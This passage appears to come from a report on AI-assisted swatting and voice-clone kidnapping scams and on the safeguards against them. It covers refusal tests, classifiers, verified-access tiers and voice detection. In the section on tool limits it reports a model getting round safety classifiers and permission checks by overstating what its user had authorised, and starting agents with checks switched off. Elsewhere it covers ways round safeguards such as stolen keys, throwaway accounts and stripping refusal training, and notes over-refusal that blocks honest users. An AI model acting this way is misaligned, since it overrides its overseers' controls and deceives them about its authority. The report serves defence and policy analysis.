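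The Justice Department's announcements of the plea and sentence do not mention a synthetic voice. That is only weak evidence that Filion didn't use one, because his crime was making the threats, whatever voice delivered them. The recordings and the Dubuque police account are much stronger evidence that synthetic voices were used, but they don't show how often. The 35 recordings amount to about 9 per cent of the 375 calls, and Torswats chose which ones to post. The evidence falls well short of showing that all 375 calls used AI.

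Motherboard argued that synthetic voices let Torswats make threats at scale with little effort while concealing the caller's own voice. Concealment is a plausible benefit for someone who published the recordings, but the benefit of scale is doubtful. Filion averaged about 22 calls a month, which one person could easily make without software. The caller in NPR's log reached more places in one day than Filion called in an average three months. Torswats also claimed to have made a call in an ordinary voice in April 2023, and Motherboard heard no sign of synthesis in it.

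The voice software probably didn't let Filion make many more calls, but it may have made Filion more willing to make them. This would fit Brundage and colleagues' argument about anonymity and psychological distance, but the public record contains no evidence either way.

### Why the FBI does not mention AI

Other swatters besides Torswats have used computer-generated voices. In August 2022, someone using such a voice took credit for a false call about Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, according to a police report described by Vice. The University of Washington Police's *False alarm swatting calls and AI assisted scams* describes some threats against schools and colleges as "computer generated". Neither description establishes that AI produced the voice.

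Later accounts mention AI more directly. In a Good Morning America report on the calls to schools, Don Maue, a media specialist at Duquesne University, said that advances in AI had made computer-generated voices increasingly believable. The Week wrote in 2024 that some swatters were using "AI-generated or synthesized voices and effects". APCO International, an association for people who run emergency call centres, tells its members that swatters increasingly use "AI-generated or pre-recorded audio".

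APCO's statement covers both recordings and AI-generated voices, so it could be true even if most of the increase came from recordings of people speaking, which need no AI. Its one-page summary gives no figures or cases that would separate the two. APCO hears from many call centres, so its impression is worth taking seriously, but a call taker who notices an odd voice usually can't find out how it was made.

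The FBI has issued two public notices on swatting and did not mention AI in either. It published *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide* in April 2025 and updated it in August 2026 with a list of warning signs. In the update, the FBI says swatters traditionally targeted private individuals they disliked, but it now sees more calls about schools, hospitals, government offices, places of worship and transport centres, which callers make to disrupt operations or spread fear.

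Both notices mention other technology that swatters use, and the FBI names AI in its warnings about hacking and its fraud statistics, so the omission is probably not due to a general reluctance to discuss technology. The notices may leave out AI because investigators seldom establish that a voice came from it, or because it makes no difference to the advice. Some of the warning signs concern how the caller sounds, and a synthetic voice could show them as easily as a person could. The FBI was also writing for the public, whereas APCO was writing for managers who have to train staff and buy equipment.

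The FBI's silence about AI should therefore lower confidence only somewhat that AI voices are common in swatting. Suppose the FBI would mention AI 60 per cent of the time if such voices were common and 20 per cent of the time if they were rare. Silence would then be twice as likely if they were rare (80 per cent against 40), which would halve the odds that they are common. The second notice updates the first, so its omission of AI adds less evidence than the same omission from a separate investigation would. APCO and the FBI can both be right if call centres hear more artificial-sounding voices but investigators rarely trace one to an AI tool.

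### No confirmed call by an agent

A synthetic voice speaks words that a person or another program has chosen. In an agent, a language model would choose the words, and might also choose the target and place the call. No public court record, police notice or press investigation appears to confirm that a language model agent has planned or placed a swatting call. There is also no confirmed case of a swatter using a language model to write what a synthetic voice then said.

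An agent could plausibly make a false emergency call, because Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment showed that voice agents can already deceive people over the phone. But the participants were playing secretaries, not emergency call takers, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a call would succeed. Commercial models may also refuse to take part.

An agent would probably add little to a single call. The bigger concern is that copies of an agent could call many places at once. That could overwhelm call centres even if most calls failed, because staff would still have to answer each one.

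If someone used an agent for swatting, outsiders might not find out. Investigators might detect a synthetic voice in a recording of the call, but they could not tell from the recording whether a person or a model had chosen the words. For that they would need the offender's computer, a confession or the developer's logs. The lack of a confirmed case therefore suggests that agents have not become a well-known swatting tool, but it is weaker evidence that nobody has ever used one.

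### When the person calling is sincere

AI-made voices and images can also bring armed police to a false emergency without a swatter calling them. The offender deceives a relative or another ordinary person, who then asks for help in good faith.

In 2025 a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, called 911 after a caller claimed to be holding her mother at gunpoint. The call appeared to come from her mother's phone, and she heard a voice in the background that sounded like her mother, Axios reports. Officers traced the phone to the mother's workplace, then saw its location start to move. They made a high-risk stop of a car, a procedure used when occupants may be armed. The driver had nothing to do with the call, and the mother was safe.

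A resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a similar call on 17 July 2026. The caller ID showed the name and number of the resident's daughter, and a voice like hers said that someone had kidnapped her at gunpoint. A second voice demanded a ransom. Police found the daughter safe in Jefferson City and unaware of the call, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*. No payment or arrest was reported.

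Authorities in both places attributed the voices to AI, but the published accounts contain no mention of a recording or recovered software that would prove it. A frightened person who hears a voice briefly can mistake a stranger for a relative, and listeners in experiments often did so even when calm. Police certainly responded, and they would have responded in much the same way if an actor had supplied the voice.

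The Boone County Sheriff's Office called its case a "swatting incident", but it does not fit the usual meaning because the callers wanted a ransom and had nothing to gain from the police coming. Police involvement probably helped to defeat the scam by establishing that the daughter was safe. The danger, as in swatting, is that officers act on a false account of a gunman and may meet innocent people who do not know why the officers are there.

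Image generators have also led to false emergency reports. In 2025 pranksters sent relatives AI-made pictures of a stranger inside their home, hoping for a frightened reply, but some recipients called the emergency services. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned that October that officers sent to such a call would treat it as a real burglary. The use of AI is clearer here than in the kidnapping calls, because pranksters shared the images and reactions themselves.

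Software that detects synthetic speech on an emergency line would not help in any of these cases, because the caller is a real, frightened person who believes the story. Somebody has to check the story itself, for instance by contacting the supposed victim.

### No reliable count

The United States has no reliable national count of swatting, let alone of swatting with AI. NPR's figure of 182 schools came from local news reports over less than six weeks. In an undated notice, the University of Washington's police reported swatting at more than 250 colleges, 100 high schools and an unspecified number of other schools in one year. The Educator's School Safety Network, a private group, found that false reports of shooters made up almost two-thirds of violent incidents at schools in one school year, according to Governing. The group counts a false report as a violent incident because it sets off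 the same response as a real one and can cause similar trauma. These figures cover different periods and kinds of school, so they cannot be added into a national total or used to show a trend.

A count also depends on how its compilers define an incident. The caller who contacted 80 places on 21 April 2022 could appear as one offender, one campaign or 80 incidents. Court statistics would miss nearly all of Filion's activity, because the four charges cover only about 1 per cent of the calls. Two agencies with identical cases will report different totals if one records a kidnapping scam as swatting and the other records it as fraud.

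The FBI has a system for sharing reports of swatting, but police forces don't have to report every case. Keven Hendricks, a New Jersey police officer who investigates swatting and has been swatted, wants national reporting to be compulsory, according to Baker. APCO International also asks for central reporting and consistent definitions.

Better reporting would show whether swatting is increasing, but to measure AI's part in it, investigators would also have to record whether the voice was synthetic, how they knew, and whether the words came from a person or a model. Without that information, a rise in reports of artificial-sounding calls could mean that more swatters use AI, that more use recordings or older speech software, or that call takers have learned to listen for odd voices.

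## Safeguards in the model and the account

Investigators often can't tell whether AI produced a swatter's voice. The company whose software made the voice may have a record of the audio and the account that requested it, and could have refused to make the recording. Developers of voice generators and language models can intervene at several points, from the opening of an account to the weeks after a crime, though each measure burdens honest users in some way.

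### Opening an account

People can often open an ordinary account with just an email address or phone number, plus a payment card for paid features. A developer can also ask for proof of identity and limit how many requests each account makes. Proof of identity makes it easier to trace offenders and harder for them to return after a ban. Request limits mainly hinder misuse that depends on volume, such as mass phishing, and do little against a single swatting call.

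Request limits and identity checks work best together. If a developer allows each account 1,000 requests a day, an attacker who wants to make 48,000 in a day needs 48 accounts. The limit is only a nuisance if an account takes a minute to open, but it is a serious obstacle if each account requires a different person's identity document. The agent that attacked Perplexity used more than 40 disposable accounts, so easily opened accounts are a weakness.

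Identity checks can fail too. The North Korean worker hired by KnowBe4 passed a background check with a stolen identity. The checks also require honest users to give up some privacy, and people without accepted documents may lose access. No developer appears to have published figures on how much misuse these checks prevent.

### Refusing the request

After training a model on a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. This makes a refusal likely but not certain. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) points out that a model may respond differently to the same request at different times.

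Early refusal training focused on conversation, and it was unclear whether the training would carry over to agents. *AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, tested this with 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task required several steps with simulated tools. The team scored whether the agent refused and, if it didn't, how much of the task it completed. Several leading models complied with many of the tasks, even without any attempt to bypass their safeguards.

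Anthropic found a similar gap in early 2026, when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on operating a computer through its graphical interface. The tests revealed some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. The previous model had similar results, so the problem had probably gone unnoticed for at least one model generation.

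Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports two newer tests. In the first, coding agents received 61 malicious requests and 61 that were harmless or could be used for attack or defence. Anthropic ran each request ten times. The second test consisted of 112 harmful tasks that required operating a computer. Anthropic switched off its extra safeguards for both tests, so the results mostly reflect the models' training.

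| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests helped | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 5 refused malicious coding requests least often but harmful computer tasks most often, so a model that does well in one setting may not do well in another. Its coding gap of about seven percentage points is only four of the 61 requests, which makes the coding ranking uncertain.

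An average refusal rate of 90 per cent can also describe very different models. One model might refuse 55 of the 61 requests every time and always help with the other six. Another might refuse every request nine times out of ten, so someone who asked ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting help at least once. The published averages don't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

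Stricter training can make a model less useful to honest people. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more requests it should have accepted. A model can sometimes avoid this trade-off by helping with only part of a request. In one test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a scene about a deceptive phone call for a novel but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well in a real call.

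### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier can catch a harmful request that the main model would have answered. Fable 5.1 has two stages of checks for hacking. A "probe" monitors the model's internal activity in all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as they do with Fable 5.

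In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially every harmful example. This is good evidence that they recognise the kinds of attack Anthropic expected, but weaker evidence that they would recognise kinds it did not expect. People sometimes bypass safeguards, and Anthropic describes bypassing these as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful use is rare. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A million sessions would include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 harmless sessions, so only about 1 flag in 106 would be right. In general,

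share of flags that are right = h × c ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × w)

Here h is the share of sessions that are harmful, c is the share of those the classifier catches, and w is the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags. Because h is so small, reducing w improves the accuracy of the flags much more than raising c does. If the classifier caught every harmful session, only 1 in 101 of its flags would be correct, but if it instead wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions, about 1 in 12 would be.

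A second check can reduce w. If a second classifier has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 90 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones will be flagged by both. If only these count as flagged, nearly half of the flags are right, but about five more harmful sessions are missed. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the second classifier is more likely to misjudge a session that the first misjudged.

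Long agent sessions can be especially prone to false alarms if a classifier checks each step. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, a harmless session of 200 steps has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but it counts a flag as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that kind of use. Flags on honest security testers whose work falls into a blocked category are not counted, so the false-positive rate can be low even when many honest people can't get help.

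The safeguards can also affect people who do no security work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on a test of command-line work that contained no security tasks, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered anyway. Paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the older model that takes over blocked requests. Handing work to a weaker model may therefore create another risk.

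### Limits on tools

The program that runs an agent can pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. A restaurant-booking agent, for example, might show the user an email before sending it or ask before paying a deposit. These interruptions take time, and someone who sees dozens a day may start approving them without reading them.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions protects users from the agent's mistakes, but it does much less to prevent misuse, because the person giving approval is the offender. It can still slow an offender down, because nobody could approve thousands of requests one by one in a few minutes. However, a developer can require approval only in software it controls, and Rescorla notes that an agent's tools may run on the user's own computers. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had built its own program around Claude Code, so it could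 choose when a person had to approve a step.

Limits are more useful when the user cannot change them. A company that runs a phone tool for agents could cap the number of calls or block emergency numbers. Blocking emergency numbers would stop agents on that service from making swatting calls in the most direct way, but it could endanger a user who cannot speak and relies on the tool to call for help. No public study appears to have measured how well such limits prevent misuse.

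The program has to enforce these limits itself, because a model may not follow them. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

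### Monitoring, bans and sharing

Some misuse, such as the fake partners on the dating apps, becomes clear only when investigators look across many sessions. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they also work out who was behind it when the evidence allows.

Investigators can weigh much more evidence than a classifier can, which helps justify a harsher response. If Anthropic banned an account after every flag from the classifier in the example above, it would ban about 105 honest users for each offender. Passing the request to an older model does much less harm when the classifier is wrong.

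After banning an account, Anthropic uses what it learned to improve its classifiers and policies, and shares some findings with governments and other companies. Sharing makes bans more useful because a banned offender can otherwise move to another developer. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each of the operations in its September report, but there are no public figures on how much misuse this prevented or how many banned users came back. Bans can also come too late to protect the first victims, as in the Claude Code extortion case.

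Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to process their conversations and may store them. Business customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data must set up a separate form of safety processing to use its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model through the API.

### When defenders need the same help

Security professionals and attackers ask for much of the same help. Both look for flaws in software and write exploits, which professionals use to prove that a flaw is serious. Their requests may be worded identically. The professional's request is legitimate because the system's owner has agreed to the test, but a model usually cannot check this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

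Refusing all requests to find software flaws would hurt defenders. Rescorla cites a report by Mozilla that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. But Rescorla thinks it is unclear how well safeguards can distinguish legitimate security research from an attack.

Anthropic tries to separate defenders from attackers partly by the form of the software. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This rule helps many defenders, but attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, and a company that depends on an old program may have only the compiled version.

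Another safeguard is to verify who is using the model. OpenAI started a verified-access programme for security work in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove that they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of a product set called Daybreak and has two tiers above ordinary access.

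| Access | Who can apply | Main uses | Safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Reviewing and repairing code | Standard |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Standard |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, controlled research on flaws | Fewer refusals |

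GPT-6.2 Astra did best on AISI's Zero Energy range, and OpenAI reserves its less restricted form for the top access tier. Reduced refusals are off by default even after approval, and customers may not resell their access or use it to serve outsiders. Some safeguards stay on at every tier. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* includes help for approved users who still get unexpected safety messages, so verification does not eliminate false alarms.

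Individual applicants must show a government identity document. Since 1 September they have also needed a passkey held on a physical device instead of a password, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anyone who does not comply can still use ChatGPT but loses the extra access.

These checks establish who a person is and perhaps where they work, but not whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. An approved employee could also still commit crimes. Individuals cannot apply directly for the top tier, which may exclude independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. No public figures compare misuse by verified and ordinary users.

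### Releasing the strongest models in stages

Developers can also give defenders a strong model before everyone else. Anthropic sent a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June, working with the US government, it released Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and sold the same model to the public as Fable 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had widened the approach by November, when its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply for Mythos access for security or biomedical work.

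The head start is probably short, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests within six months. That is enough time to repair many flaws, but only for organisations that have access or use software that someone with access has checked. Others may not benefit until they install the repaired versions.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause has no fixed end date, and Anthropic says it will last until the classifiers improve.

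Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a delay of at least six weeks to the training of Anthropic's next model. This is separate from a delay to a model's release, although CyberScoop's headline describes the six-week delay as one. The training delay is mainly meant to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Thieves who obtained the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring.

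The pause is credible evidence that Anthropic sees a weakness in its classifiers, because delaying a product costs money and admitting the weakness is embarrassing. The company's confidence in Fable 5.1's safeguards is consistent with this, since a classifier that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. Outsiders cannot see exactly what standard Anthropic is applying, but CyberScoop reports that the company has given evaluators from METR and other organisations "employee-like access" to its models, which could allow some independent checking.

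### Consent and watermarks for voices

A voice-cloning service can check whether a person has agreed to have their voice cloned, for example by asking them to read out a new sentence and comparing their voice with the submitted recording. This makes it harder to clone a stranger's voice from an online video, but it can also exclude people who have lost their voice to illness and want to rebuild it from old recordings.

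Many services have done much less. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical safeguard to ensure that the speaker had consented. Some may have added one since.

A service can also recognise famous people and refuse to copy them, as Rescorla suggests for image generators. A similar check on voices could have blocked the fake Biden robocall, but it would not protect a family from a clone of a relative's voice that the service does not know. It also would not stop a caller from using a stock voice that imitates nobody, which is all that most swatting calls require.

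A watermark is a hidden signal that software adds to a recording so that a detector can later identify it as AI-made. It barely affects honest users if they can't hear it. But Rescorla writes that people can already remove some image watermarks, and that there are theoretical reasons to doubt that any watermark can be permanent. Audio watermarks probably face similar problems. Someone also has to run the detector, and a frightened parent or an emergency call taker is unlikely to have one. Watermarks are therefore more useful to investigators who have a recording than to the person who answers the phone.

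### Stolen keys and open-weight models

An API key identifies the account that pays for a model's use. Someone who steals a key looks like the account's owner, so identity checks don't stop the thief, and any ban affects the owner first. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys to pass as other customers, and the agent that attacked Perplexity was seeking similar access.

Refusal training and classifiers still apply to requests made with a stolen key, because they respond to the content of the request. The danger is greater if the key belongs to a verified security team whose account gets fewer refusals, which helps explain why OpenAI requires stronger protection for such accounts. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from IP addresses the customer has registered, so a stolen key alone is not enough to use the model.

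Few of these safeguards apply to open-weight models. A person who downloads one can run it without an account, a classifier or monitoring. The model's refusal training remains, but Rescorla writes that people can reverse it with little loss of the model's ability, and that altered versions of popular models are already widely available. The developer cannot recall a model after releasing it.

Rescorla concludes that safeguards on commercial models cannot stop sophisticated users, who can use open-weight models instead. The safeguards are "modestly effective" on models that run on the developer's computers, though developers are in an arms race with people trying to defeat them. Rescorla therefore recommends concentrating on preventing harm at later stages, for example by fixing the software that hospitals and power companies depend on.

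One reply is that safeguards are still worthwhile if they make misuse harder or expose the people responsible. Rescorla accepts part of this, noting that offenders who switch to open-weight models must provide their own computing power and will get slightly worse results. But these drawbacks may not deter them much, because AISI found that open-weight models are cheap to run and only a few months behind.

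The traces left by using a commercial model matter more. Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign and warn its targets only because the hackers used Claude. The hackers behind the French website attacks used leading commercial models even though they also ran their own, so even groups with an alternative may accept some risk of exposure to get better results. Rescorla's argument is strongest for well-funded groups that can run a good model themselves, and weaker for the many offenders who still rely on commercial accounts, including the 832 whose accounts Anthropic banned in a year.

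## Safeguards at the target: phone networks, call centres, payments and law

Offenders can switch to an open-weight model when a commercial one refuses, so the people and organisations they target need their own defences. For example, a company rule that nobody may send money based on a single phone call works equally well whether the caller is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent.

### Closing the ways into a network

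Fast updates shut out attackers who study published fixes to find the flaws they repair, but meeting the Swiss NCSC's 24-hour target can mean installing an untested update that breaks the system it should protect. A hospital might update its public website the same day but test updates for the machines that run its wards before installing them.

Stronger sign-in methods, such as passkeys, greatly reduce what an attacker gains from a successful phishing message. A passkey is a secret held on the user's device. The device uses it to answer a challenge from a website only if the site's address matches the one where the user registered. A fake login page has a different address, so it gets nothing that works on the real site. A passkey doesn't help if a thief copies a login token after the user has signed in, or persuades a helpdesk to reset the account.

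Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In 2026 Anthropic reported results from Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access to its model Mythos Preview. The model searched open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of them. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 per cent) deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic projects that the full set contains nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, assuming the checked flaws are typical of the rest.

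Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a fix yet and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a reason to withhold them, since details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but outsiders then cannot check much of the result.

A single version of Firefox fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos had found, two versions after Mozilla fixed 22 found with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Mozilla has a well-staffed team, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers who could not work at that pace. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* calls repair the real bottleneck, though Sonatype sells software security products and benefits from that view.

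### Checking a request for money

The usual defence against an impersonator is to hang up and ring the real person. This works even if the scammer made a familiar number appear on the screen, because faking an incoming number doesn't redirect calls made to it. But the number has to come from the victim's own records. In the fraud scheme that US prosecutors announced in November, the fake executive allegedly referred employees to a fake lawyer, so ringing the lawyer would have reached another impostor.

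NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* suggests that families agree on questions a scammer couldn't prepare for, and repeats the FTC's advice to call back. A secret code word serves the same purpose, provided it isn't something like a pet's name that appears on social media. But a frightened parent has to remember to ask for it, and no public experiment appears to have measured how often people do.

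Companies can require a second person to approve large payments. In a hypothetical example, each approver has a 10 per cent chance of falling for a fraud. If they judge it independently, both will fall for it 1 per cent of the time. If they attend the same fake video meeting, and the second is 80 per cent likely to believe it when the first does, both will fall for it 8 per cent of the time. The second approver should therefore check the request separately instead of relying on the first approver's account.

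Banks can add checks that don't depend on the customer's memory. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the customer if they don't match. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 to most individuals and very small businesses that are tricked into making a bank transfer. The rule doesn't cover companies as large as Arup. The sending and receiving firms split the cost of each refund, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments.

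AI can also help banks stop fraud. The Next Web reports that a bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This one case doesn't show how many frauds the model would miss or how many legitimate payments it would delay.

### Signed caller ID

Scammers and swatters often disguise the number they call from. The main technical defence in the United States is STIR/SHAKEN, described in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The caller's phone company sends a digital signature with the call, along with the number and a grade for how much the company knows about the caller. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that they have the right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The company that delivers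 the call checks the signature to see whether anyone has altered this information on the way.

The FCC had to make phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The system doesn't work on older equipment, and calls that pass through it lose their signatures. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8 per cent of calls arrived signed and 33.8 per cent had an A-level attestation. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures cover only its own customers. According to TNS (2025), another supplier, 84 per cent of calls between the largest US carriers were signed in the first half of 2025, but only 21 per cent of those from smaller carriers were.

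So a missing signature is weak evidence that a particular call is false. Suppose 1 emergency call in 1,000 is false, and that all false calls and 45.2 per cent of genuine ones are unsigned. Only about 1 in 450 unsigned calls would then be false. A good grade doesn't prove that a call is honest either. In TransNexus's data, robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of calls graded A and 7.8 per cent of those graded C, but the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed.

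In 2025 the FCC proposed giving companies with older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another form of authentication, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. In May 2026 it proposed stricter standards for the grades, along with measures to cut off companies that let illegal calls through. Even complete coverage would authenticate only the number, not who was speaking or whether the story was true. The FCC also forbids phone companies to block a 911 call unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful. For emergency lines, signatures are therefore more useful for tracing a hoaxer afterwards than for screening calls.

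### Detecting a synthetic voice

Software that detects synthetic speech could warn a bank or an emergency call centre that a caller's voice may be synthetic. This is difficult over phone lines because detectors often rely on traces in the high frequencies, which phone compression discards (*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, 2025).

The most realistic public test is Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), in which 80 people acted out honest and fraudulent calls to a bank, using ten voice generators and at least 16 types of phone. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of real voices, the best all-round detector caught 88.2 per cent of synthetic voices fed directly into the call and 76.3 per cent of those played through a loudspeaker. Detectors trained only on standard research recordings did much worse. The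 choice of training recordings mattered more than the size of the detector. A small detector trained on realistic recordings beat models about 90 times larger that had not been trained on them.

New voice generators are a bigger problem for detectors. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on ten recent voice systems. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. The best detector scored 28.98 per cent, and four of the eight scored 47 per cent or worse.

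The best detector's error fell from 26.7 to 17.4 per cent when Sharma and Wang added noise to the synthetic voice recordings but not to the real ones. This result is probably not encouraging, because the detector may have separated noisy recordings from clean ones rather than fake voices from real ones.

Some detectors catch most unfamiliar fakes but also flag many real recordings. In *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026), several detectors caught 94 to 100 per cent of fake speech from four unfamiliar sources, but they also wrongly flagged 9.3 to 28.2 per cent of unfamiliar human recordings. The paper's own detector wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the human recordings, but it caught only 82.5 per cent of the fakes from one generator.

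Newer compression methods make real and fake voices even harder to tell apart, because they use a neural network to rebuild the speaker's voice at the receiving end, which can leave the same traces in a real voice as in a fake. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), one detector's equal error rate rose from about 9 per cent on a standard test to 43 per cent on audio that involved such compression. Training a detector only on the new audio reduced its error on that audio to about 20 per cent, but its error on the standard test was 52 per cent. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained to use these compression traces as a clue were the most fragile.

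Even Microsoft's result would cause problems on an emergency line. At the US call volume that Bookman reported, a 1 per cent false alarm rate would mean about 6,000 wrongly flagged calls a day. A bank can respond to a false alarm by asking the customer another question, which does much less harm than doubting someone who needs an ambulance.

### Handling a doubtful emergency call

According to *The Terrifying New Tactic Used to Harass Public Officials* (Smith, 2024), a call taker who suspects a hoax still has to send help. This is because most of the calls that call takers doubt may be real, even when their judgement is good. For example, if a region received 100,000 calls of a certain kind and 1 in 1,000 was false, 100 would be false and 99,900 real. Call takers who doubted 80 per cent of the false calls and 2 per cent of the real ones would doubt 80 false calls and 1,998 real ones.

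If call takers held back help for five minutes on every doubtful call, they would delay about 25 real emergencies for each hoax. If one person died in every 200 of those delayed emergencies, about ten people would die. The rates are invented, but the result depends mainly on how rare hoaxes are. If half the calls were false, call takers with the same judgement would delay only one real emergency for every 40 hoaxes. Reports of school shootings may be closer to half false, but wrongly delaying help at a single real shooting could lead to many deaths.

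Sending officers at once and telling them about the doubt avoids most of this problem. Jeremy DeMar of Intrado, which supplies technology to emergency call centres, recommends this in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). DeMar also advises call takers to alert a supervisor when something seems wrong, and argues that AI should not decide alone whether a call is genuine. However, officers who expect a hoax may be less ready for a real gunman. They can judge better from a specific message, such as "the school office reports nothing unusual", than from "probably a hoax".

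Many emergency call centres have no written procedure for swatting calls, according to APCO International's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). The report surveyed 766 people in emergency communications. Of these, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the past year, and 60 could not say whether they had. People most affected by swatting were probably more likely to respond, so the true share who have dealt with it may be lower. The survey reached only a small part of the more than 7,000 emergency call centres in the United States.

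APCO recommends written procedures and training with realistic scenarios. It also recommends that centres arrange contacts in advance with schools and company security staff, so that a call taker can quickly ask what is happening at the site before a heavily armed team goes in. Only 152 respondents said they report incidents to the FBI, compared with 598 who report to local investigators. A national database, which 445 respondents wanted, could show that several counties had received the same hoax before another county sent officers out.

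In an APCO survey, call takers with swatting training said they felt more confident, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate. The survey also recorded 262 reports of AI-generated voices, which call takers identified from how the caller sounded. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that people now recognise only 64.1 per cent of genuine recordings as real, down from 72.7 per cent in 2021, while their ability to spot fakes has hardly changed. Training call takers to distrust odd voices could therefore lead them to doubt more real callers, so it is safer to train them to check the caller's story.

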